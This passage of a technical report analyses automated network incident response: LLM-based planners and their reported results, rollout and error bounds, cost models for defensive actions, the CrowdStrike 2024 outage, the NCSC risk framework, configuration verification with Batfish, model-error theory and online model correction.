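All these planners choose from a short list of actions. The responder in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, February 2026) has no such list, because a language model both proposes the actions and simulates their results. The team fine-tuned this 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples.

The responder tracks the recovery with six flags, one for each repair stage already listed: contained, assessed, preserved, evicted, hardened and restored. All six start at 0, and the incident is over when all are 1. At each step, the responder goes through the following cycle.

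1. It estimates the current flags from the logs and adopts an assumption about the attacker's tactics.
2. It proposes three candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, it predicts the next flags and the next alert, and then writes three rollouts that continue until all six flags are 1.
4. It averages the cost of the three rollouts and carries out the cheapest candidate.
5. It compares the type and priority of the real alerts with its prediction. If they differ significantly, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picks more likely tactics from a fixed set, and the next cycle starts from the revised assumption.

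The fine-tuned model predicted all six flags correctly in 98% of test cases. It was worse at predicting alerts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both failing to predict alerts and predicting ones that don't occur, it scored 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns but 0.57 for normal activity. In the last step of the cycle, an ordinary burst of user activity could therefore be mistaken for a sign that the assumption about the attacker was wrong.

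A more serious limitation of the flags is that the model's instructions allow them to change from 0 to 1 but never back. In a rollout, then, no action can undo containment or destroy evidence, so the worst a bad action can do is waste time. Isolating the file server would set "contained" to 1, and the comparison would not account for the loss of the logs.

The published version of *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* compares the responder with three general-purpose models and with the earlier planner from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025). The incidents come from four collections of recorded logs.

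| System | Recovery time (abstract units) | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 responder | 10.3 | 3% |
| Earlier planner | 13.46 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

Recovery with the paper's method was 23% faster than with the earlier planner and 36% faster than with Gemini 2.5, the best of the three general-purpose models. The paper's headline claim wrongly gives the lead over leading general-purpose models as up to 23%. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

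Recovery time is measured in units rather than minutes. An action counts as one unit, or two if it is superfluous, and a failed recovery counts as 20, so pulling out a network cable counts the same as copying a hard drive. GPT-5.2 identified the superfluous actions, although it had also helped the responder revise its assumptions. The scores of the other four systems are identical to those that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu published in August 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed. If the team reused those scores, the responder and its competitors were scored by different judges, which may account for part of the 23%.

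Comparisons between versions of the same system avoid this problem. Removing fine-tuning raised the recovery time from 10.3 to 20.87 units. Removing lookahead raised it to 16.2, almost exactly Gemini's score, and removing revision of the assumed attack raised it to 12.62. Lookahead therefore reduced the recovery time by more than a third. The team suspects that revision helped less because most test incidents need only about five actions, which leaves little time for a wrong assumption to cause harm.

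### What lookahead can prove about useless actions

Language models sometimes propose actions that sound right and achieve nothing, such as patching a program that the machine doesn't run. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged:

J(s) − E[ J(s′) | a, s ] = 0

J(s) is the expected number of steps from state s to full recovery. The planner generates three candidate actions, runs three rollouts for each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. A useless action takes up a step without bringing recovery any closer, so its rollouts should be longer.

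They prove that this filter works under certain conditions. If at least one candidate is useful, and there are enough rollouts for the averages to be accurate, the planner never picks a hallucinated action as long as

δ > 2η · J_max · (J̃_max + 1)

Here δ is the smallest improvement that any useful action brings. J_max is the longest true recovery time from any state, and J̃_max is the longest predicted recovery time. η is the model's prediction error, measured as the worst-case total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next states.

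This condition is very strict. If every useful action saves at least one step and no recovery takes more than ten, η must be below 1/(2 × 10 × 11), or about 0.0045. The February responder's 98% accuracy corresponds to an average η of roughly 0.04, about nine times too high, and the theorem requires the limit to hold for every state and action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model may still filter well, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

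The filter can't help if all the candidates are useless. If the model hallucinates with probability h, the chance that N independent candidates are all useless is hᴺ. Nobody knows h exactly, so Hammar and colleagues estimate it from L sampled actions and bound the error:

P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²L)

where h̄ is the measured rate. Suppose 3 of 30 sampled actions are useless, a rate of 10%. With 99% confidence, the true rate is then below about 38%, and the chance that three candidates are all useless is below 0.38³, or about 5%.

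In the experiment, the hallucination rate stayed below the bound but fell roughly linearly, rather than exponentially, as the number of candidates grew. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to having only three rollouts per candidate. Differences between incidents may also contribute, because extra candidates help least on incidents where the model hallucinates most often. For example, if the model never hallucinates on half the incidents and does so 20% of the time on the other half, its average rate is 10%, but all three candidates are hallucinated in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.1% if the rate were 10% on every incident.

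The proof treats δ as positive, which is true only if no action lengthens the recovery time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a defender that might take a harmful action, such as wiping the wrong disk, though it does cover one that might waste time.

Lookahead still reduced the average recovery time from 20.87 to 13.46 units and failed recoveries from 7.75% to 3% across 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms. But Hammar and colleagues recommend that in most cases a person check the actions before execution.

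### How many rollouts are enough

Both language-model planners use only three rollouts per action. In the file server example, isolating at once leads to a theft in about 27% of rollouts, compared with about 4% if the defender moves the logs first. With three independent rollouts for each option, the planner would pick the wrong one about 45% of the time, usually because none of the three rollouts of isolating at once included a theft. With 30 rollouts for each option, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

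Three rollouts probably work better in the published tests because outcomes there vary much less. The planner counts steps to recovery, and no single rollout can contain a loss 25 times as large as usual.

Rare disasters need far more rollouts. Suppose isolating a server costs $20,000 but has a 1% chance of corrupting a database, which would cost another $5 million. Isolation then costs $70,000 on average, so blocking only the outgoing traffic for $40,000 would be better. There is a 97% chance (0.99³) that three rollouts all miss the disaster, in which case the planner estimates the cost of isolation at $20,000 and chooses it. In the other 3% of cases, at least one rollout includes the disaster and the estimate jumps to about $1.7 million or more.

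To have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, the planner needs M rollouts such that

1 − 0.99ᴹ ≥ 0.95

which gives M = 299. As a rule of thumb, an event with probability p takes about 3/p rollouts, so a disaster with a chance of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. For three candidate actions, 299 rollouts each make 897 per decision. That is about a hundred times as many as the February responder runs, and it already takes some 20 minutes to plan five actions.

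Tree search helps a little because it runs most of its simulations on the action that looks best. If that action has a rare disastrous outcome, tree search is more likely to find it than a planner that divides the same number of simulations equally among the actions.

Engineers can also make the simulator produce the disaster more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If they raise its probability from 1% to 50%, each rollout with the disaster gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each rollout without it a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is still correct, and even ten rollouts will almost certainly include the disaster. But they have to know which event to make more frequent and how likely it really is. With a hand-built simulator, they can look up that probability and change it. A language model can write a rollout in which the database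 fails if asked, but engineers have no reliable figure for that rollout's weight.

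## The damage a defensive action can do

Every rollout in the file server example used $20,000 as the direct cost of isolating the server. This covers the work employees lose while they can't open their documents, but leaves out everything else that depends on the server.

### What goes into the cost

A planner's cost function can add up the harm from the attack and the harm from the defence like this:

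C(s, a) = L + Σᵥ wᵥ · (1 − uᵥ) · t + E + V

L is the loss from the attack itself. For each service v, uᵥ is the share that still works after the action (1 is normal, 0 is stopped), wᵥ is the loss from an hour without the service, and t is the length of the interruption in hours. E is the value of any evidence the action destroys, and V is the value of the visibility the defender loses.

Reinstalling a laptop, for example, removes the intruder's program along with the traces of what he did. Suppose the laptop's memory shows that he copied ten employees' passwords. If the defender saves the memory first, the company resets ten passwords. If the defender reinstalls first, nobody knows which passwords he has, and the company resets all 1,000 at $30 each in lost time. E is then $29,700. (All prices in this section are invented.)

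V is harder to set, because missing logs do no harm until a later decision goes wrong. Engineers can add a fixed charge, like the $150,000 in the two-step example. They can instead withhold the missing alerts from the simulated defender in each rollout, so that its later mistakes raise the average cost, but doing both counts the same harm twice.

### One isolated server, three stopped services

To find the uᵥ, the planner needs a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each service to whatever it needs. The table gives one for the example company.

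| Service | Needs | Price per hour | With the file server isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | File server | $5,000 | Stopped |
| Order system | File server and customer database | $3,000 | Stopped |
| Warehouse printing | Order system | $4,000 | Stopped |
| Payroll | File server or the backup machine | $1,000 | Working |
| Email | Mail server | $2,000 | Working |

The planner marks the file server as unavailable, then marks every service that needs something already marked and has no alternative, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass marks shared documents and the order system, which stores its invoices on the file server. The second marks warehouse printing, because the delivery notes come from the order system. The warehouse printers would stop even though they have no connection to the file server and the intruder never touched the warehouse.

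Isolating the server for four hours costs $48,000 in total. The shared documents account for the original $20,000, and the order system and the warehouse add $28,000. Leaving the server connected after a single alert costs about $33,000 on average, so the defender should no longer isolate it.

The combined damage from several actions isn't simply the sum of the damage each does alone. Payroll keeps running if the defender isolates either the file server or the backup machine, but stops if it isolates both.

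Drawing the graph is much harder than doing the calculation, partly because the person who connected the order system to the file server may have left the company years ago. Traffic records help, but they show only which machines communicate, and a program may contact ten machines but need only three. Engineers can identify those three by cutting the connections one at a time in an emulator.

### From fixed responses to impact estimates

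In 2002, Toth and Kruegel proposed estimating the harm from a response before carrying it out. They observed that administrators could not keep up with their intrusion alerts, and that most automatic response systems chose responses from a fixed table. Their system uses a model of the network's users, services and firewall rules. It temporarily adds each candidate response to the model, computes how much the response would hinder legitimate use, and prefers the one that does the least harm. In this report's terms, the system is a planner that looks one step ahead.

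Practitioners ran into the same problem. In April 2002 a contributor to the mailing list of Snort, an intrusion detection program, described a product that blocked any attacking address for half an hour. He could make it shut out the network's own administrators by faking attacks from other people's addresses. Knobbe's reply, *Re: Cisco PIX firwalls* (2002), preserves his message. An attacker can therefore use the defender to cause an outage, and the more damage a defensive action does, the more reason he has to fake the alert that triggers it.

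A few years later, Bagchi and colleagues at Purdue University designed ADEPTS for systems in which many services interact, such as online shops. It responds to intrusions automatically, mainly by containing them within part of the system.

Later systems vary in how much of this harm they count. Hammar's model of CAGE-2 includes a graph of dependencies between services, and *FOE-Dreamer* penalises the defender when users lose their sessions. The language-model planners of 2026 count only time or the number of actions, with no extra penalty for stopping a service that the whole company needs. They therefore account for less of this harm than the 2002 method did.

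### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new detection rules, and more than 8 million Windows computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. There was no intruder, and in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) CrowdStrike described the release as part of its regular operations and apologised for a widespread outage.

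CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The company's protective program, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the two rules released in July required something specific there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list of values, which crashed Windows.

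CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule in several ways, and all of them missed the fault.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | Every test rule accepted anything in field 21 |
| Stress test on various operating systems | The test rule matched any possible value |
| Earlier rules of this type in live use | None of them used field 21 |
| Validation of the July rules | The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values |

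No test put a specific requirement in the 21st field. The build process didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values, and the sensor didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike also released the rules without a staged rollout, which would have sent them to a small group of machines first.

The validator was in effect a model of the sensor, and it assumed one more input than the sensor supplied. A planner that relied on it would have predicted no harm, however many rollouts it ran. A dependency graph of the kind in the table would also have missed the fault, because new detection rules don't cut any connections. But loading the file onto one ordinary Windows machine running the actual sensor would very probably have revealed it, since the crash happened at the next relevant message event from Windows.

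CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release and sends it to successively larger groups of machines, pausing after each group to collect data. If 1% of the 8 million machines had received the July file first, about 80,000 would have crashed, which would still have been a serious incident. The pauses also delay protection against new attacks.

The outage also shows that the company's dependency graph should include the security sensor, because every protected machine depends on it. Payroll can switch to the backup machine if the file server fails, but not if both machines run the same sensor and crash on the same bad update. An average damage per machine would hide this shared risk, because it counts 8 million simultaneous crashes the same as 8 million separate ones. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

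### The NCSC's risk framework

In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, introduced it in *One does not simply defend agentically*. He begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Attackers have to find an exploit and avoid detection, while defenders, besides their technical work, have to satisfy the people whose systems might break.

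Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. Martin adds that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Under the framework, an organisation estimates the risk of each defensive action it might automate and identifies those with the lowest risk. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these often involve advising a person rather than changing a system directly. In the file server example, the company might first automate a report on the unfamiliar program and automate isolation much later. Advice still carries some risk, because an analyst might follow a bad recommendation and isolate the server anyway.

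Chismon points out that defenders already use risky techniques by preparing in advance. Testers attack an application before it goes live, and security teams export data from live systems and look for intruders on a separate platform. This is sensible but helps less with containment, which has to change the live system to have any effect.

If a company rates each type of action only once, its ratings, like a playbook, can't take account of what else is happening on the network. It would do better to recompute them from the dependency graph at each alert.

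### How to show that a low-risk action is low risk

Chismon also calls for research into deterministic proof that supposedly low-risk actions really are low risk. According to ITPro, he suggests, for example, that AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or take a program apart to establish exactly which network calls it could make.

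Logs show only the connections that programs made during the logging period, so six months of logs can miss a tax program that runs every January. Analyzing the program can include the January connection, but it may also include connections that never happen in practice. For a safety proof, it is better to include too many connections than to miss some. If a list contains every real connection and some extra ones, a firewall change that cuts nothing on the list also cuts no real connection.

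In symbols, let K be the set of connections that a change would cut, and N the set that essential programs could ever need. The change leaves every essential connection in place if

K ∩ N = ∅

Chismon's examples are about finding N. Tools for finding K have existed for years.

The NCSC has since added an AI chapter to its book of research problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, in November it advised organisations facing automated attack tools that AI-based defence would eventually be the best answer but would take time to mature. It recommended prioritising basic security measures in the meantime.

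### Computing which connections a change will cut

Batfish, a tool that Fogel and colleagues introduced in 2015, calculates how a network will handle traffic without sending any. An engineer or an automated defender can use it to find K for a proposed firewall rule as follows.

1. Give Batfish the configuration files of the routers and firewalls, together with information such as how they are connected.
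2. Batfish computes the routes and filters that result, and therefore where each device would send or drop a packet. The original version did this by translating the files into Datalog, a language for logical rules, as *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes.
3. Make a second copy of the files, add the proposed rule, and repeat the computation.
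4. Ask for every difference between the two networks. Batfish calls this query differential reachability, and it compares the places that a packet can reach before and after the change.

Suppose the rule blocks all traffic from the file server to outside addresses. The comparison would list the route the intruder is using to steal documents, and perhaps also a forgotten nightly copy to a cloud backup. If the company sends its logs to an outside monitoring service, that connection would appear too, so the comparison can also show some of the visibility the company would lose.

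The big advantage of this analysis over rollouts is that it covers every possible packet. The source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol take up 104 bits in an ordinary packet header, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, too many for any test to send. Analysis tools can work with whole sets of packets at once, such as everything from the file server to port 443, so a rare connection, which random rollouts could easily miss, is as easy to find as a common one.

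Such analysis can handle more than toy networks. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) uses two of Batfish's tutorials as tests, one with about 8,500 lines of routing information and the other with about 200,000. It translates the networks into NetKAT, a mathematical language for describing how networks forward packets, so that differential reachability can be checked by testing whether two expressions are equivalent.

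The guarantee depends on Batfish having current files and interpreting every manufacturer's commands correctly. If an administrator changed a firewall by hand this morning and Batfish has last night's file, the proof applies to last night's network. *Plankton* (2019), which presents another configuration checker, reports an attempted comparison with a tool that relied on Batfish's parser. The parser could not handle the real configurations used in the comparison, except for a public dataset from Stanford, on which the check failed at a later stage. That result is seven years old and is weak evidence about Batfish today, but a company should find out before an incident whether Batfish can read the company's files.

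Some defensive actions don't appear in these files at all. Disabling an employee's account changes no route, and neither did CrowdStrike's update.

Configuration analysis can identify the connections an action would cut, but it can't show how the software that uses them would respond. Suppose Batfish correctly reports that isolating the file server would cut it off from the order system. The order system might save its invoices locally and send them later, in which case the company would lose almost nothing. It might freeze, or it might record orders as paid without storing the invoices, leaving staff to spend a week finding the gaps. Batfish can't distinguish these cases because the routers' configuration files are the same in all three. Running the real order system in an emulator can show which would happen, so it makes sense to use configuration analysis to find the connections and then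 emulate the loss of the important ones.

### Who sets the prices

None of these methods can determine how bad it is to lose the order system for an hour. Somebody has to decide, and the people best placed to know often have reasons to exaggerate. The manager of the order system wants it to stay up, and a security vendor may want credit for every attack it stops.

A security team's incentives will probably lead it to overestimate the harm of isolating a system. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, noted that a team whose AI-driven firewall change breaks remote access may face an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit (his comments appear in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*). The team is easy to blame for an outage that the defender causes, but people may never notice a theft that the defender prevents.

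How much does a wrong price matter? If isolation costs C and reliably stops the theft, and an undisturbed intruder causes an average loss of L, the defender should isolate the server when the probability of an intruder is above

p* = C / L

The table shows this rule applied to four sets of costs, after one alert and after two independent alerts. L is again 80% of the cost of a completed theft.

| Prices used | p* | One alert (8.3%) | Two alerts (89%) |
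|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation $20,000, theft $500,000 | 5% | Isolate | Isolate |
| Isolation $48,000, theft $500,000 | 12% | Leave connected | Isolate |
| Isolation $380,000, theft $500,000 | 95% | Leave connected | Leave connected |
| Isolation $48,000, theft $5 million | 1.2% | Isolate | Isolate |

The third row adds the possible loss of a large customer to the cost of isolation, and the fourth adds a large fine to the cost of the theft. Either addition might be a fair estimate, or it might have been included because one manager argued for it persuasively.

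After one alert, lowering the estimated cost of isolating the server from $48,000 to $20,000 reverses the decision, which changes at about $33,000. After two alerts, leaving the server connected is the better choice only if isolation costs more than about $356,000, over seven times the original estimate. Precise cost estimates are therefore most useful when the evidence is weak. A planner can report the cost at which its choice would change. A manager who can't say whether an outage costs $48,000 or $70,000 may still be sure that it costs less than $356,000.

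Money is a poor measure of damage where an interruption could injure someone. Rik Ferguson, of the security company Forescout, warned that in medical and industrial systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack (Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*). An infinite penalty on any action that might stop a ventilator would rule that action out only if another option had a finite penalty. If an intruder is about to stop the ventilator, doing nothing also carries an infinite penalty, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The hospital would have to compare the probabilities that each choice stops the ventilator, and those come from the same model, which may misrepresent the network.

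## When the model is wrong

Suppose the defender isolates the file server because it predicts this will stop a theft, but the theft continues. The defender needs to know what kind of mistake it made, because a remedy for one kind may not fix another.

### Four sources of error

| Source of error | Example at the file server | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description of the network | The model leaves out the server's second network connection | Comparing the model with the real network |
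| Wrong picture of the attacker | The model assumes that he wants to copy the documents, but he wants to destroy them | Planning for several kinds of attacker |
| Chance | Isolation stops 95% of such thefts, and this was one of the other 5% | Nothing, though the defender can allow for it |
| Conditions unlike the training data | The model learned from ordinary weeks, and the attack comes during an office move | Data from such conditions, or at least a warning that there are none |

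Errors about the network often come from an outdated digital twin. They are separate from errors about the attacker, as in the formula from *CyberWorld*.

Wrong assumptions about the attacker can delay the right response even if the network model is perfect. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a program that demands a ransom, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. Researchers later found that NotPetya was built to destroy data.

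Chance is easy to mistake for a fault in the model. If the model gives a break-in attempt a 0.3 probability of success, one successful break-in says almost nothing about whether 0.3 is right. Out of 100 attempts, about 30 should succeed, give or take five, so 50 successes would show that the model is wrong. But a defender rarely sees the same attack 100 times. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.)

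Unfamiliar conditions are hard to notice because a learned model returns a prediction for any input, and the prediction looks the same whether the model was trained on many similar cases or none.

### How errors accumulate

In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next. If a model has a 98% chance of being right at each step and its errors are independent, its chance of being right at all n steps is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 90% for five steps, 74% for 15 and 36% for 50.

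Errors usually aren't independent, though. If they all come from one connection missing from the model, a rollout that never involves that connection may be right throughout, while one that does may be wrong at every step from then on. A first error can also lead the model into a situation that never occurs on the real network, and its accuracy in that situation may be much lower than 98%.

Many errors don't matter. If the model wrongly predicts at step 3 that a laptop is clean, and the defender restores the laptop at step 4 anyway, the rest of the rollout may still be correct. Planning depends more on predicting how bad the outcome will be than on predicting the exact sequence of events, so it is more useful to know how far off the predicted outcome can be.

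### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on this error in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), as part of their work on algorithms that learn a model while acting. The result is now called the simulation lemma, and a common modern version is below.

Let T be the real transition function and T̂ the model's. The L1 transition error, ε, is the largest total difference between their probabilities for any state and action:

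Σ |T̂(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε, summed over the next states s′

Suppose a server has a 1% chance of failing at each step, but the model's estimate is zero. The model's probabilities for "keeps running" and "fails" are each off by 0.01, so ε is 0.02.

The lemma uses rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the most that a policy can earn in total is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If V is a policy's real expected total from some state and V̂ is the model's estimate, then

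|V̂ − V| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With ε = 0.02, the estimate can be off by up to 0.95 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.8 out of 20.

1. In a single step, the model puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, which is 1% here.
2. Ending up in the wrong state can change the later total by at most 20. One step's error therefore changes the estimate by at most 0.95 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.19.
3. The same error can occur at every later step, each time discounted by another factor of 0.95. The discounted steps add up to 20, and 20 × 0.19 = 3.8.

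A model that misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step can make the estimate of a policy's value wrong by up to 19% of the scale. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives distant events more weight, this limit rises to 99%, too loose to be of much use to the defender.

The actual error can come close to the limit. Suppose the server earns 1 point for every step it runs. The model leaves out the 1% chance of failure and estimates the server's value at 20. If a failure is permanent, the true value is 16.8, so the estimate is 3.2 too high. If the server instead comes back after one step, the true value is 19.8, so the estimate is 0.2 too high. The model's ε is the same in both cases, but the error in the estimate is about 17 times as large when the failure is permanent. Engineers with limited time should therefore first check the model's predictions about things the company can't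 undo, such as deleted backups.

The lemma requires ε to bound the model's error for every state and action. An average accuracy of 98% in testing doesn't establish this, since the model may be right about idle laptops nearly all the time and wrong about isolated servers half the time.

### Why planning makes errors worse

The lemma covers a policy chosen independently of the model's errors. A planner, however, chooses the action that looks best in the model, and an action can look best because it is good or because the model overstates its benefits.

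Suppose ten possible responses each cost $50,000 on average, and the model's estimates of those costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about $34,600, and with 100 responses the lowest will average about $24,900. The planner picks the response with the lowest estimate, but that response still costs $50,000 on average.

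So far the planner has lost nothing, because all ten responses are equally good. Suppose there is also an eleventh, which the company has used so many times that the model correctly estimates its cost at $45,000. It is the best choice, but the planner will pick it less than 3% of the time, because at least one of the other ten almost always looks cheaper. In terms of the lemma, the best policy may look 3.8 points worse than it is and the chosen one 3.8 points better, so planning in the wrong model can lose up to 7.6 points out of 20.

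Running more rollouts doesn't help when the model is wrong, and a more thorough search can even make things worse. Suppose a simulator counts lost work only at the end of each step. A defender that isolates the server and reconnects it within the same step would block the attacker, and the simulator would record no lost work. A person testing the simulator might never try this, but a search through thousands of sequences probably will, and it will then spend most of its simulations on similar sequences.

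Policies trained in imagination can learn to exploit the same errors. *CyberWorld* and *FOE-Dreamer* limit this by returning regularly to the simulator or test network for new recordings. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in the model, the new recordings show it failing and the model can improve. When a planner runs on a live network, the failure shows up only after it tries the trick on the company's servers.

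### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to look less far ahead. Over H steps without discounting, the reasoning behind the lemma limits the error to

(ε/2) · H(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.02, the possible error is 0.1 out of a maximum of 5 points for five steps, and 1.9 out of 20 for twenty steps. Looking four times as far ahead multiplies the possible error by 19.

The planner does not account for anything that happens after the last simulated step, such as the later harm from losing the file server's logs. An estimate of later harm can fill this gap, but it is also a prediction and can be wrong.

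Engineers can choose the rollout length by testing the model on recorded incidents. They start it from a recorded situation, let it predict without further observations, and note when its predictions become no better than a simple guess, such as "nothing changes". If that happens after step eight, the last seven steps of a 15-step rollout are no more useful than the guess.

### Several models and a penalty for disagreement

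Engineers can also train several models, called an ensemble, each on a different random sample of the recordings. The models' predictions should be similar for situations that resemble many recorded cases, and tend to differ for situations that resemble few. Engineers can therefore use disagreement between the models as a warning of unfamiliar conditions, which a single model can't provide.

The table shows five models' estimates for two responses to an alert on the file server.

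| Model | Block outgoing traffic | Move the server to another zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $31,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $29,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $28,000 | $42,000 |
| Average | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Standard deviation | $1,400 | $22,000 |

Moving the server is cheaper on average, but the models barely agree on anything about it. A planner can add a penalty for the disagreement:

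score = average cost + λ × standard deviation

When λ = 1, blocking traffic scores $31,400 and moving the server scores $47,000, so the planner blocks traffic. If λ were below about 0.24, it would still move the server.

Each estimate in the table has to be an average over many rollouts in one model. Otherwise the standard deviation also includes random variation between rollouts, and the planner would penalise an action for having variable outcomes even when every model gives those outcomes the same probabilities.

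An ensemble of five models needs five times the training and, for the same precision within each model, five times the rollouts. The 299 rollouts per action needed for a one-in-100 disaster become about 1,500.

More computing power can't fix a blind spot that all the models share. If the recordings never include an isolation during the nightly backup, all five models may make the same wrong prediction. CrowdStrike's tests before its 2024 outage also shared a blind spot.

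The penalty also favours doing nothing. Recordings of a company network contain thousands of hours in which the defender waits and perhaps a dozen isolations, so the models' predictions will agree most closely about waiting. During an attack, waiting may be the most harmful choice, and a large λ would make the defender choose it because it is common in the recordings.

### Correcting the model during an attack

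Shorter rollouts and ensembles limit the harm from a wrong model but don't correct it. The defender can also correct the model as evidence comes in. In his thesis, Hammar calls it unrealistic to assume a perfect model of the infrastructure, and notes that the first four papers in the thesis do so. The fifth presents conjectural online learning, the method in the 2024 paper that cites NotPetya. The final version of that paper is *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025).

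The method treats defence as a game in which the state is the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker can try to compromise another server or wait, and the defender can recover the servers or wait. Recovery interrupts service, while the penalty for waiting grows with the number of compromised servers. The defender starts with a set of candidate models, θ, and a probability ρ for each. It then repeats these steps.

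1. It observes the latest alerts.
2. It makes the candidates that predicted those alerts more probable and the others less so: ρₜ(θ) ∝ P(oₜ | θ, bₜ₋₁) · ρₜ₋₁(θ).
3. It draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities and updates its belief about the servers.
4. It predicts the attacker's strategy by working out what he would do if he also planned a certain number of steps ahead. The defender learns that number in the same way as the model.
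5. It looks ahead with the drawn candidate, acts as if that candidate were true, and returns to the first step.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that fit best, even if none is correct. Each candidate must start with some probability, and every alert the defender could see must be possible under at least one of them. For the network model, the proof also requires the true parameters to stay fixed. "Best fit" means the smallest value of

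K(θ̄) = E[ ln( P(o | θ) / P(o | θ̄) ) ]

where θ is the truth and θ̄ a candidate. K is zero if the candidate predicts the evidence perfectly, and it grows as the candidate gives too little probability to things that happen.

The candidate that fits best can still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose that when one detector raises a false alarm, a second does too 10% of the time. The defender considers only two possibilities, 1% and 50%. K is about 0.14 for the 1% candidate and 0.37 for the 50% candidate, so the defender will settle on 1%. After 100 clean cases, it will typically favour 1% by billions to one. When both detectors then raise an alert, it will put the probability of an intrusion at 89%, when the correct figure is 45%. More data makes the defender more confident in the 1% candidate, and only a wider set of candidates would help.

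A second theorem limits how far the resulting strategy can be from the best one. If the candidate predicts the game correctly ℓ steps ahead, then

error after lookahead ≤ (2γˡ / (1 − γ)) × error of the base policy

Longer lookahead reduces this limit because the theorem assumes that the model is right for all ℓ steps. The simulation lemma allows the model to be wrong, so its limit grows with each extra step, and the two results are consistent. The theorem still gives little reassurance in practice. With γ = 0.95, the factor is 38 for one step of lookahead and does not fall below 1 until ℓ reaches 72, while the computation grows exponentially with ℓ.

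### How well online correction worked

In simulation, the defender took five steps to identify which of two lookahead lengths the attacker was using, and 18 steps to identify which of two possible numbers of clients was correct. In another test, the attacker's attempts always succeeded, but the defender considered only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8. It still settled on the best-fitting candidates. The defender's costs rose as its conjecture moved further from the truth, which is consistent with the simulation lemma. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities the defender assigned to the candidates never settled.

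Learning slows as the number of candidate lookahead lengths and network models grows. The method took about 7 minutes to converge with two lookahead lengths and a known network model, but more than three hours with four lengths and 192 models. An intruder could finish long before then, so the defender would need to do most of its learning before the attack.

Hammar and colleagues also ran the method on a digital twin with 64 servers, where the alerts changed halfway through the run. They compared it with Snort, an intrusion detection program that can also block traffic.

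| | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium-priority alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker as from a client. The change reversed that ratio, so a fixed rule that blocks medium-priority alerts would block mostly clients. The learning defender adapted and was among the best both at sparing clients, along with Snort set to block high-priority alerts, and at stopping the attacker, along with Snort set to block medium-priority ones.

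This test was easier than the conditions the method is meant to handle. The defender's two candidate models were exactly the two sets of probabilities in the table, so the right model was always available. The attacker also followed a fixed strategy of attacking at every step. The test shows that the defender can switch between two known models, but a real change would rarely match a model prepared in advance.

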